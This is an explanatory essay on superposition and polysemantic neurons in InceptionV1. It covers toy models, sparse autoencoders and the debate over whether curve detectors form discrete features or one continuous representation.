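An invented example shows how 16 neurons could represent 17 features. Suppose each neuron detects a different dog feature with an activation of 1, and a car adds 0.25 to all 16. A later neuron that gives each of them a weight of 0.25 receives 16 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1 from a car but only 0.25 from a single dog feature. That unwanted 0.25 is called interference. A bias of −0.5 followed by a ReLU removes it and reduces the car signal to 0.5, which the next layer can double.

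Sharing can also fail in this example if three dog features are active at once. Together they would contribute 0.75, and after the bias the later neuron would respond as if a car were present at half strength. If the car feature were spread over more neurons, each dog feature would interfere less.

The circuit shows that the car feature is distributed and that the neurons carrying it are polysemantic. But it is a single example, and the idea that it saves neurons is an inference from the weights. Showing that the whole layer represents more features than it has neurons would require counting the features.

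### How overlapping directions can be read back

A layer with $n$ neurons can have only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. But the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$, so a layer could represent far more features than it has neurons if some interference is tolerable. Elhage and colleagues argue that it is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs. For example, most positions in an image contain neither a dog head nor a car, so features for these two objects would rarely interfere if they shared neurons.

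A small example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, has three features and two hidden units. The units are linear, so they can output negative numbers, unlike InceptionV1's neurons after the ReLU. The three features have directions of length 1, spaced 120° apart:

$$w_1=(1,0),\quad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

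If the features have strengths $x_1, x_2, x_3 \ge 0$, the hidden units hold $h = x_1w_1+x_2w_2+x_3w_3$. To read a feature back, we take the value of its direction and apply a ReLU. Since any two of these directions have a dot product of −½, the result for feature 1 is

$$\hat{x}_1=\max\big(0,\;x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3\big)$$

and the other two follow the same pattern.

| Active features, each at strength 1 | Hidden units | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
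|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, its interference with the other two is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the readout is exact at any strength. When two features are equally active, the readout gives each at half its true strength. If one of the two is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one disappears from the readout. Three equally active features cancel out, leaving the hidden units with the same values as for an empty input, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

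The shared code works better when features are rarely active. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others and always at strength 1. A network that uses one unit for each of two features and always outputs zero for the third has an average squared error of $p$. The shared code has an error of $1.5p^2+1.5p^3$. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the shared code's error is 0.00015, about 66 times smaller than the other network's 0.01. At 50%, the shared code is slightly worse than dropping the third feature.

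This trade-off requires the ReLU. Shi and colleagues consider two features that point in opposite directions along a single unit. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers almost all of their variance, but the best readout without one never recovers more than half. A linear readout has interference even when only one feature is active, so it gains nothing from the two rarely occurring together.

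Having many features in total is therefore less of a problem than having many active at once. According to a result by Garg and colleagues (2026) that Shi and colleagues review, the number of units needed for a linear readout to work for every combination of $k$ active features grows almost as fast as $k^2$, but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

### What small trained networks do

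A code written by hand shows only that sharing is possible. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find out whether training produces sharing. They used artificial data because no one knows the true list of features in a real network. Each feature was zero most of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also had an "importance", which set how much errors in it counted toward the loss (the error that training minimizes).

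In the simplest version, the network squeezed the features into fewer linear hidden units and then reconstructed them with the same weights, a bias and a ReLU. When a single feature is active at strength 1, the loss has two parts:

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\max(0,\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{i\ne j}I_j\max(0,\,W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

Here $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $I_i$ its importance and $b_i$ its bias. The left part shrinks when the network represents a feature well, and the right part grows when features interfere. In the triangle, $W_j\cdot W_i$ is −½ for every pair, so both parts are zero with no bias. Without the ReLU, negative interference would raise the loss as much as positive interference, and representing more features than there are units would never lower the loss.

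With five features and two hidden units, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important, each with its own direction. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so each feature adds about 0.31 to the readouts of its neighbors. Training made the biases slightly negative, which cuts off these small false signals.

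We can learn little about individual neurons from these linear units, because without an activation function the neurons' axes are not special. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network with a ReLU on each of its 40 hidden neurons. Its task was to output the absolute values of 100 features, which could now be positive or negative. One neuron can handle a feature's positive values and another its negative values, since $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. If features don't share neurons, 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. Each feature was 80% as important as the one before it, so the 21st was only about 1% as important as the first.

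| Chance that a feature is active | What the 40 neurons do |
|---|---|
| 100% or 30% | All are monosemantic |
| 10% | A few are slightly polysemantic |
| 3% | A small number are highly polysemantic and represent features of low importance |
| 1% | More are polysemantic, but many still represent one feature |
| 0.3% | The polysemantic neurons mix even more features |
| 0.1% | All are highly polysemantic |

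Pure and mixed neurons coexisted in the middle of this range, and the pure ones tended to represent the most important features. Elhage and colleagues judged how polysemantic the neurons were by eye, from plots of the weights, so the categories are approximate, but the overall trend is clear.

Many neurons in the toy network also had one primary feature with a large weight and some secondary features with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from the primary feature, and its weak ones from a mixture. Small secondary features could also explain the weak activations of the curve neuron 3b:379, which Cammarata and colleagues attribute partly to subtle curves. We can't tell from the toy network which explanation is right.

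The weights also show how a network can protect one feature at the expense of another. In what Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition, a neuron has input weights of 2 and −½ for two features, and output weights of ½ and 2. An input of 1 on the first feature gives an activation of 2, so the network outputs a correct 1 for the first feature and a false 4 for the second. An input of −1 on the second feature gives an activation of ½, so the network outputs 1 for the second feature and only ¼ for the first. A separate neuron strongly inhibits the second output whenever the first feature would cause the false signal, and the final ReLU turns the resulting negative number into zero.

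Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each replicated some of the experiments with linear hidden units. Redwood's researchers found that the conditions for superposition changed considerably with the activation function, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues expected the mixture of pure and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes would.

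### Why curve neurons could stay pure

If sharing is so useful, it may seem strange that InceptionV1 has any pure neurons. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis and colleagues approached this as a problem of dividing up a limited resource. They defined the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

$$C_i=\frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j(W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

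A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=\tfrac23$, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of hidden units. The total can never exceed that number, so a network that gives one feature more capacity has less left for the rest.

In the model that Scherlis and colleagues studied, the best solution gives the most important features a full dimension each and ignores the least important ones. Features in between can share dimensions, but only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If a feature is usually zero and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1, its kurtosis is $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that it is active, so it passes the threshold if it is active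 less than a third of the time.

Frequency also affects how much space a feature gets. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of the pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposites and the rare feature disappeared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that rare features are natural candidates for sharing, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

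Under this theory, curve neurons and 4e:55 can exist in the same network. Curves appear on almost every kind of object and many later neurons rely on them, so a false curve signal could cause errors in many places. Car fronts matter for far fewer images. The theory also fits the observation that polysemantic neurons are more common in InceptionV1's later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges detected earlier.

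But it's not clear that curves are frequent in the relevant sense. Strong activations of 3b:379 are very rare, and most positions in most images don't contain a clear curve at one particular orientation. If only frequency mattered, we might expect curve neurons to be polysemantic too. Importance would have to explain much of the difference, but Elhage and colleagues say that nobody knew how to estimate the importance or sparsity of features in real models. So the theory explains how curve neurons could be pure, but we couldn't have used it to predict that they are.

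How features share space also depends on whether they occur together. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on pairs of features that never occurred together, the networks represented each pair as opposite directions in one dimension. Features that always occurred together got separate dimensions if there was room. This pattern fits the circuit that mixes cars with dogs. It may also fit the double curve neurons in mixed3b, since curves at two very different orientations rarely occupy the same spot. It fits 4e:55 less obviously, because that neuron responds to both cat faces and cat legs, which often appear in the same photograph. However, when there was too little room for features that always occurred together, the toy networks merged them into one, and something similar could have happened in 4e:55.

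### Mixing by chance

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and we rotate both feature directions by 45°. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that superposition is a property of the feature directions, and that we can't diagnose it from the responses of individual neurons.

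Neurons can also mix features by accident. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) trained a network similar to the simplest one of Elhage and colleagues, but with at least as many hidden units as features and a penalty on the size of the activations (L1 regularization). Some neurons ended up representing two features, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

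The cause is how the weights change early in training. The initial weights are random, so each feature starts with a slightly larger weight on one neuron than on the others. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes all of them toward zero with the same strength. The larger weights grow, the smaller ones vanish, and eventually each feature depends on a single neuron. But two features can have their largest weight on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and this pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the interference is negative, so the ReLU at the output sets it to zero, and both features can stay on the neuron.

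With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, two given features have the same winning neuron with probability $1/m$, and their signs are opposite half the time. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so we should expect around

$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac1m\cdot\frac12=\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, this comes to 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range of widths, and the results fit the formula fairly well. The expected number only falls to one when the layer has about 16,000 neurons, 64 times as many as there are features.

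This mechanism doesn't apply directly to 4e:55, which has positive activations for both cats and cars. In the toy network, a shared neuron is positive for one feature and negative for the other. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that sharing could also be harmless if two features never occur in the same context and the context shows which one is present, but the main experiments didn't test that case. A reader of the post pointed out that the training data contained only one feature at a time, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect would be worth measuring.

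The car circuit is also hard to explain as this kind of accident, because the race leaves each feature on a single neuron, and the car feature is spread over several. The responses of a neuron like 4e:55 don't show which of the two origins it has, or whether it has both.

Several experiments could help tell the two apart:

- *Make the layer wider.* If neurons mix features only because there are too few neurons, mixing should stop once there is one for each feature. If it happens by chance, it should decline slowly and continue well past that point.
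- *Train the network again from different random weights.* Chance should produce different combinations each time. Superposition should favor certain combinations, since it depends on which features occur together, although several arrangements may be equally good.
- *Duplicate a polysemantic neuron.* Lecomte and colleagues propose copying it, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing the training. If the mixing was an accident, each copy might take over one feature. But the copy also gives the layer an extra neuron, so a successful split wouldn't rule out superposition.

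In a later workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), the same group called for measuring how much performance a network would lose by avoiding polysemantic neurons. A large loss would suggest that the mixing helps the network, and a small one would make it more plausible that the mixing is accidental.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, might provide indirect evidence of superposition. With superposition, an attacker can slightly change many unimportant features so that their interference adds up in an important one. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues list later work on this connection, including Gorton and Lewis (2025) and Stevinson and colleagues (2026). But adversarial examples also have good explanations that don't involve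 superposition, so a vulnerable image classifier is only weak evidence for it.

The most direct test is to count features. If researchers could read more than 480 separate features from the 480 neurons of mixed3b, some of the features' directions would have to overlap. They first have to find features that nobody has named, usually with sparse autoencoders, and then check that the network really represents them. This check is difficult. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

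## What sparse autoencoders found in the gaps between curve neurons

The ten curve neurons in mixed3b leave gaps at some orientations. The network might still represent those curves with combinations of neurons, which examining neurons one at a time would miss. Gorton searched for such combinations with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports curve features that fill several of the gaps.

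### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is itself a small neural network. It rewrites the activations at one image position, a list of numbers $x$, as a sum:

$$x \approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, with one weight per neuron. The strength $f_i(x)$ is how much of that direction the SAE adds for this input. It is never negative, and for most inputs it is zero. The bias $b$ is the same for every input. The SAE calculates the strengths as

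$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;e_i\cdot x+c_i)$$

where $e_i$ is a second list of weights and $c_i$ a constant. So $e_i$ and $c_i$ determine when a unit is active, and $d_i$ determines what it contributes. Researchers call these units features too, although it is an open question whether each one matches something the network represents.

Nobody tells the SAE what to look for. Training only lowers a loss, which in the recipe from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that Gorton largely followed is

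$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total strength of the active features. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise halving every strength and doubling the length of every $d_i$ would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

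The penalty is necessary because an SAE usually has far more directions than the layer has neurons, so many different sums can reproduce the same activations. The penalty makes training favor sums with few active features. This fits the theory of superposition, which also assumes that few features are active at once.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Anthropic measured this on a one-layer language model, with 131,072 features in each SAE:

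| Penalty $\lambda$ | Average number of active features | Normalized reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut the number of active features to a fifth and more than quadrupled the error. The loss alone can't determine which value of $\lambda$ is right. Anthropic's researchers choose the value that gives the most useful features for later analysis, and they acknowledge that a low loss is not their ultimate goal.

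The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, which researchers call shrinkage. If an input contains a single feature with strength $s$ and a direction of length 1, the SAE minimizes its loss by outputting $s-\lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. Later designs avoid shrinkage, for example by keeping only the $k$ strongest features (TopK SAEs). An update on Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, found that at the same sparsity, TopK SAEs reconstruct activations significantly better than the type Gorton used.

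### The experiment on InceptionV1

Gorton ran ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and trained SAEs on the activations of five layers, from the first convolution to mixed3b. The SAEs had twice as many features as inputs for the first layer, four times as many for the next two, and eight times as many for mixed3a and mixed3b.

In mixed3b, the SAE covered only the 5×5 branch, which contains most of the known curve neurons. That branch has 96 neurons, and the SAE had eight times as many features, or 768. Gorton chose that number in advance, and a larger SAE would have had more features, so the count does not prove superposition.

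Gorton used one branch, reasoning that each feature probably sits in the branch with the most suitable filter size. If a feature draws on several branches, this SAE can capture only part of it. For this reason, Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained on whole layers, but studied mixed4a to mixed4e, not the curve neurons.

Gorton trained the SAE on activations from ten positions in each image, making about 500 passes until it had processed 5 billion activations. Most positions in a photograph produce small activations, especially in the background, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. This saved computation, but the SAE learned mainly from strong responses. These SAEs are therefore not well suited to resolving the uncertainty about 3b:379's weak responses, which were the least certain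 part of the case that it is a pure curve detector.

Gorton also had to correct the model, because the available PyTorch version of InceptionV1 differed from the original in one normalization step, which changed its behavior significantly. Without the correction, Gorton would have been comparing new features from one network with the 2020 neurons from a slightly different one.

To interpret the features, Gorton used feature visualization and dataset examples from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's maximum activation. For curve features, Gorton also repeated Cammarata and colleagues' test with drawn curves.

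### New curve features and split neurons

Some of the SAE's features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations that had no curve neuron, filling several gaps in the radial tuning plots.

The SAE's loss doesn't reward directions for lining up with single neurons, so the SAE could have replaced the curve neurons with quite different combinations. It largely kept them, which supports the view that these neurons are reasonable units, at least by the SAE's standard of a compact description.

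The SAE also split neurons that respond to more than one thing into separate features. For example, the three features with the largest weights on the double curve neuron mixed3b/n/359 were a double curve feature and two single-curve features, one for each orientation.

Gorton suspected that the remaining double curve was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell, while those of the two single-curve features rose. Shrinkage can't explain this pattern, because it would have lowered all three.

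A second example is mixed3b/n/376, which responds to boundaries, and more strongly when one side has fur. The SAE appears to split it into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur, at the same orientation. Earlier researchers had found neuron 44 in conv2d1, the second convolutional layer, too confusing to categorize. The SAE broke it down into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, color contrast and complex Gabor filters.

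*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes itself as a very early report. It presents these cases as examples that are expected to be representative, but doesn't test this systematically. It also doesn't report what fraction of the 768 features are interpretable, or how many polysemantic neurons the SAE failed to split.

### Could neighboring neurons fill a gap by themselves?

Adding the activations of two neighboring neurons can fill a shallow gap between them. If both neurons respond to a curve between their preferred orientations, the sum gives a direction that peaks at that curve's orientation. This doesn't work when the gap is deep, because neither neuron responds much to the curves in between.

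Suppose both neurons have Gaussian tuning curves with a maximum of 1, and each responds to the curve halfway between them with 0.7. The sum of their activations is 1.4 at the midpoint and about 1.24 at either neuron's preferred orientation, so it peaks in the gap. If each neuron responds with only 0.3 at the midpoint, the sum is 0.6 there and about 1.01 at the preferred orientations, so it dips where the new detector should peak. No other pair of weights produces a peak there, unless the feature also fires when both neurons are silent.

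An SAE feature is also a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so the same limit applies to it, and a feature that peaks in the middle of a deep gap must use additional neurons. Double curve neurons are plausible candidates. Cammarata and colleagues had already suggested that they partly explain the gaps, and the SAE's split of neuron 359 fits this idea. The new features are therefore decent evidence that mixed3b contains information about the missing orientations and that a weighted sum can extract it.

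The tuning plots are less informative about how strongly the layer represents those curves. Gorton, like Cammarata and colleagues, expressed each activation in standard deviations of that feature's or neuron's own activations. This shows how unusual a response is, but a feature that contributes little to the layer's activations can still look large if it usually contributes even less.

### The penalty itself favors splitting

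It is harder to show that the new features are the units in which the network represents curves. The training loss is lower for some ways of dividing up the activations, so an SAE would tend to learn those whether or not the network used them.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small sparse autoencoder might learn six features, one for each color and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger one could learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and describe the blue square with just one. This description is sparser, even though "blue square" is not a basic unit of the network.

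The same incentive affects double curves. In this invented example, a double curve neuron responds to both left and right curves, and two other neurons respond to one each:

| Input | Double curve neuron | Left neuron | Right neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left curve | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right curve | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An SAE with one feature per neuron needs two features of strength 1 for either input, for a total strength of 2. An SAE with features in the directions $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only one feature per input, with a strength of $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the second has the lower loss for any positive $\lambda$, and the double curve feature disappears.

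This would happen even if later layers used the double curve neuron as a single signal, such as to detect any curve at either orientation. So the result for neuron 359 fits two explanations. The network may store two separate curve features in one neuron, with the stronger penalty removing a leftover from imperfect training. Or the network may use the double curve as a unit, and the penalty splits it. Under both explanations, the double curve feature would shrink as $\lambda$ rises, so the results from the extra SAEs can't show which is correct.

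The weights from neuron 359 to later layers might show whether its two curves are one feature or two. If a circle detector uses the neuron for one curve and other neurons cancel its response to the second, the network uses the curves as separate features. If many later neurons respond to either curve without distinguishing them, the double curve is more likely to be a single feature.

Neuron 376 has a related problem, because a boundary with fur is also a boundary. Ideally, such a boundary would activate both the general feature and the fur-specific one, but *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that activating a broad feature together with a narrower one makes the representation less sparse. The broad feature may therefore stay inactive on some of the inputs it should cover. In practice, the SAE's "general" boundary feature could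 mean "boundary without fur", a category we wouldn't expect the network to need.

Switching to TopK SAEs doesn't remove this incentive. They don't penalize how strongly features activate, but they limit how many can be active at once, so describing a blue square with one feature instead of two still leaves room for another feature.

What an SAE finds also depends on its size. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on language models and found that the larger ones contained some new information, but also many finer or combined versions of the smaller ones' features. One feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". For curves, one could train SAEs with 200, 800 and 3,200 features and count the curve detectors. If the number kept growing and each detector covered a narrower range of orientations, there would be no particular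 number of missing detectors to find. Fel and colleagues go further and argue that SAEs cut one continuous curve representation into pieces.

### Does the network use the new features?

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* tests whether the features respond to curves, not whether the network relies on them. A matching direction isn't enough to show that the network relies on a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that even if an SAE has learned exactly the right direction, its feature may not be active when the property is present. Finding out what a feature does requires changing it and observing the effect.

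The usual method is ablation, which means subtracting $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the layer's activations and running the rest of the network. Such tests have given encouraging results in language models. In preliminary experiments on a four-layer model, Anthropic found that zeroing or doubling SAE features generally increased the model's error more than comparable changes in other directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine selected features lowered accuracy on a task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

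Bozoukov used a cruder version of ablation to trace a circuit in InceptionV1 from features for left- and right-facing animals in mixed4b to animal faces in mixed4c, and then to white fur and dog legs in mixed4d. Bozoukov found an activation vector that strongly matched a feature, removed the whole vector, and looked for the most affected vector in the next layer. Because the removed vector contains every feature at that position, the effect can't be attributed to any one of them. The paper presents examples and doesn't test curve features.

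An ablation of the gap-filling curve features would also need careful controls. Leaving aside the pooling step between mixed3b and the next layer, removing a feature changes the input to a later neuron with weights $w$ by

$$\Delta=-f_i(x)\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

A circle detector has large weights on the curve neurons, so $w\cdot d_i$ will be large for almost any direction $d_i$ made from those neurons, even a random one. A drop in the circle detector's activation would show that the SAE's direction contains curve information, which the tuning curves already suggest, but not that the network treats this particular orientation as a separate feature.

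It would be better to compare the SAE's feature with directions for slightly different orientations. If the network has a separate detector at 90°, for example, removing the SAE's feature at 90° should have a more specific effect than removing a similar direction at 80° or 100°. If the effects are about equally specific, the SAE has probably selected one of many possible slices of the range of orientations.

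### Would another SAE find the same features?

Research on SAEs since 2024 has given more reasons for caution, although some results are favorable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained SAEs on several modern vision systems, including the image encoder DINOv2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, and concluded that their features are valid and interpretable. But such evaluations need a baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the trained SAEs.

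The same researchers also created artificial data with known features. Three of four modern SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are right. Gorton's drawn curves are a more specific test than a general interpretability score, but Gorton's paper has no random baseline for them. We therefore don't know how many gap-filling curve features a partly random SAE would have produced from the same 96 neurons.

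If a feature belongs to the network and not just to one training run of the SAE, a second SAE trained from different random weights should find it too. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that many individual features don't recur. Each of these unstable features had little effect, but together they occupied regions of activation space that did recur from run to run. For curves, this might mean that every SAE would find the curve activations, but each would divide them at different orientations.

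The most relevant causal evidence comes from Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, who trained five SAEs for each of three settings on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired each sampled feature with the one in another SAE whose direction matched it best, removed each in turn, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

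$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first.

| Layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

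When Li replaced the second SAE with one whose directions stayed random, no pair passed. So trained SAEs find some features that recur and have the same effect on the network. The good scores of random baselines don't contradict this, because a random SAE can do well on a general test without containing a counterpart to any particular trained feature.

Few of the failures seem to occur because the second SAE has split a feature into several. Replacing the single match with a combination of up to eight features raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,795 out of 2,560 in the best setting. Li's SAEs trained on just 4,000 images, and in DINOv2's layer 6 an average of 552 features were active at once, so the SAEs on InceptionV1 could be considerably more stable.

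In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) trace another problem with SAEs, the fragmenting of visual concepts, to the way they treat each image position separately, even though neighboring positions in a photograph usually show parts of the same object. A modified SAE that accounts for the relationship between neighboring positions recovered artificial concepts better than standard designs in 96% of comparisons on average. Its features on DINOv2 were also more interpretable, although it reconstructed fine spatial detail less accurately. Gorton's SAEs also processed positions one at a time, in shuffled order, although an arc in a photograph often extends over several neighboring positions in mixed3b.

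Repeating the mixed3b experiment with several random seeds would be an easy next step. If the new curve features appeared at the same orientations every time, they would be unlikely to be accidents of one SAE. They could still be slices of a continuous representation, because the fixed tuning of the underlying neurons might lead every SAE to divide it at the same orientations.

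## The case that curves form one continuous representation

If a curve in an image turns by one degree, the activations in mixed3b change only slightly, and after a full turn they return to their starting values. Plotted with one axis per neuron, the activations therefore trace a closed loop as the curve rotates. Fel and colleagues treat the whole loop as a single feature, with orientation specifying the position along it.

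### How one loop can look like many detectors

The simplest loop is a circle in a plane. Suppose a curve at orientation $\theta$ produces the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A direction in the same plane at angle $\varphi$ then has the value

$$\cos\theta\cos\varphi+\sin\theta\sin\varphi=\cos(\theta-\varphi)$$

which peaks when the curve's orientation is $\varphi$. If a neuron subtracts 0.71 from this value and applies a ReLU, it responds only to curves within 45° of $\varphi$, and its tuning curve is a single bump. Other values of $\varphi$ give detectors for other orientations, as many as we like, but all of them depend on the same two numbers. Under the theory of superposition, we might count 36 such detectors as 36 features with overlapping directions. On the continuous view, there is one feature, and it occupies two dimensions.

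The loop is compatible with the view that the ten curve neurons are separate detectors, because any family of neurons with smooth, overlapping tuning curves will trace one. The disagreement is about whether the loop or the neuron is the better unit of analysis. The continuous view would be stronger if the loop needed far fewer dimensions than there are detectors, or if later layers used it as a whole.

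### Population codes and rotated images

Neuroscientists have long described continuous quantities this way. In a population code, each cell responds to a range of values, the ranges overlap, and the value has to be worked out from the activity of many cells. Fel and colleagues give the example of hyperacuity, in which people make visual judgments finer than the spacing of the cells that detect the stimulus. This is possible because the cells respond in degrees, and the relative strengths of their responses carry information about values in between.

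Fel and colleagues cite work by Pasupathy and Connor (2001, 2002) on area V4 of the visual cortex, where cells respond to the curvature of a boundary together with its position on the object. Fel and colleagues compare the curve representation in InceptionV1 to the earlier areas V1 and V2, and predict that deeper layers should have a richer, V4-like code, but they don't test this. The analogy is compatible with both views, because a V4 cell can have a clear preferred curvature and still be part of a population code. This is why Pospisil and colleagues could fit a tuning model to one cell at a time.

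In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) studied how families of features in InceptionV1 itself change under rotation. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that reconstructs several sets of activations from one list of feature strengths. Gorton used 32 sets from mixed3b, which were the activations at one point of an image under 16 rotations and those for its mirror image under the same rotations. The crosscoder received only the activations for the original image and had to predict all 32 sets. Each feature therefore has 32 directions, and 16 of them show how the activations should change as the image turns in steps of 22.5°. For a curve feature, these 16 directions are like snapshots along the loop.

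Comparing a feature's snapshots with one another shows its symmetry. As expected, the snapshots of curve features matched only after a full turn, while those of a line feature also matched after half a turn. Gorton then compared different features, shifting one feature's snapshots to find the best match, so that two curve features at different orientations counted as similar. The features formed recognizable families, which were more clearly separated than those of an ordinary SAE.

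This shows that the curve features are related by rotation, but not whether they are parts of one continuous representation. The similarity measure ignores rotation by design, so it would also group ten separate detectors if they were rotated copies of one another. Gorton mentions evidence that the curve features form a manifold (a smooth shape with few dimensions, such as a circle or the surface of a sphere), but cites only a social media post for it.

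### Why sparse autoencoders cut a loop into pieces

If orientation lies on a circle, the penalty used to train an SAE can favor splitting that circle into many features. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the SAE covers it with four directions at right angles. A curve halfway between two of them activates both at a strength of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. With ten directions, 36° apart, the total is at most 1.05, and with 36 directions it is at most 1.004. The reconstruction is perfect each time, so a penalty on total strength always favors adding another direction, although each addition lowers the maximum total by less. The number of curve features the SAE finds then depends on its size and penalty, not on the number of curve features in the network.

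Fel and colleagues make a similar argument for SAEs that limit the number of active features. An SAE needs several directions at once to represent a point on a curved shape exactly, but a single direction can approximate a small region of the shape. When very few features can be active, the best solution is to use one direction for each region. We should therefore expect an SAE to produce these curve features when the underlying feature spans several directions.

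Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes:

| Outcome | How the SAE represents the shape |
|---|---|
| Capture | A small, fixed group of features represents every point on it |
| Shattering | Different features represent different regions and rarely fire together |
| Dilution | Many overlapping features fire, and no small group is sufficient |

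They tested this on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAE captured the shapes best when it could use about four features at a time, which was the number of shapes in each sample. With fewer active features the shapes shattered, and with more they became diluted.

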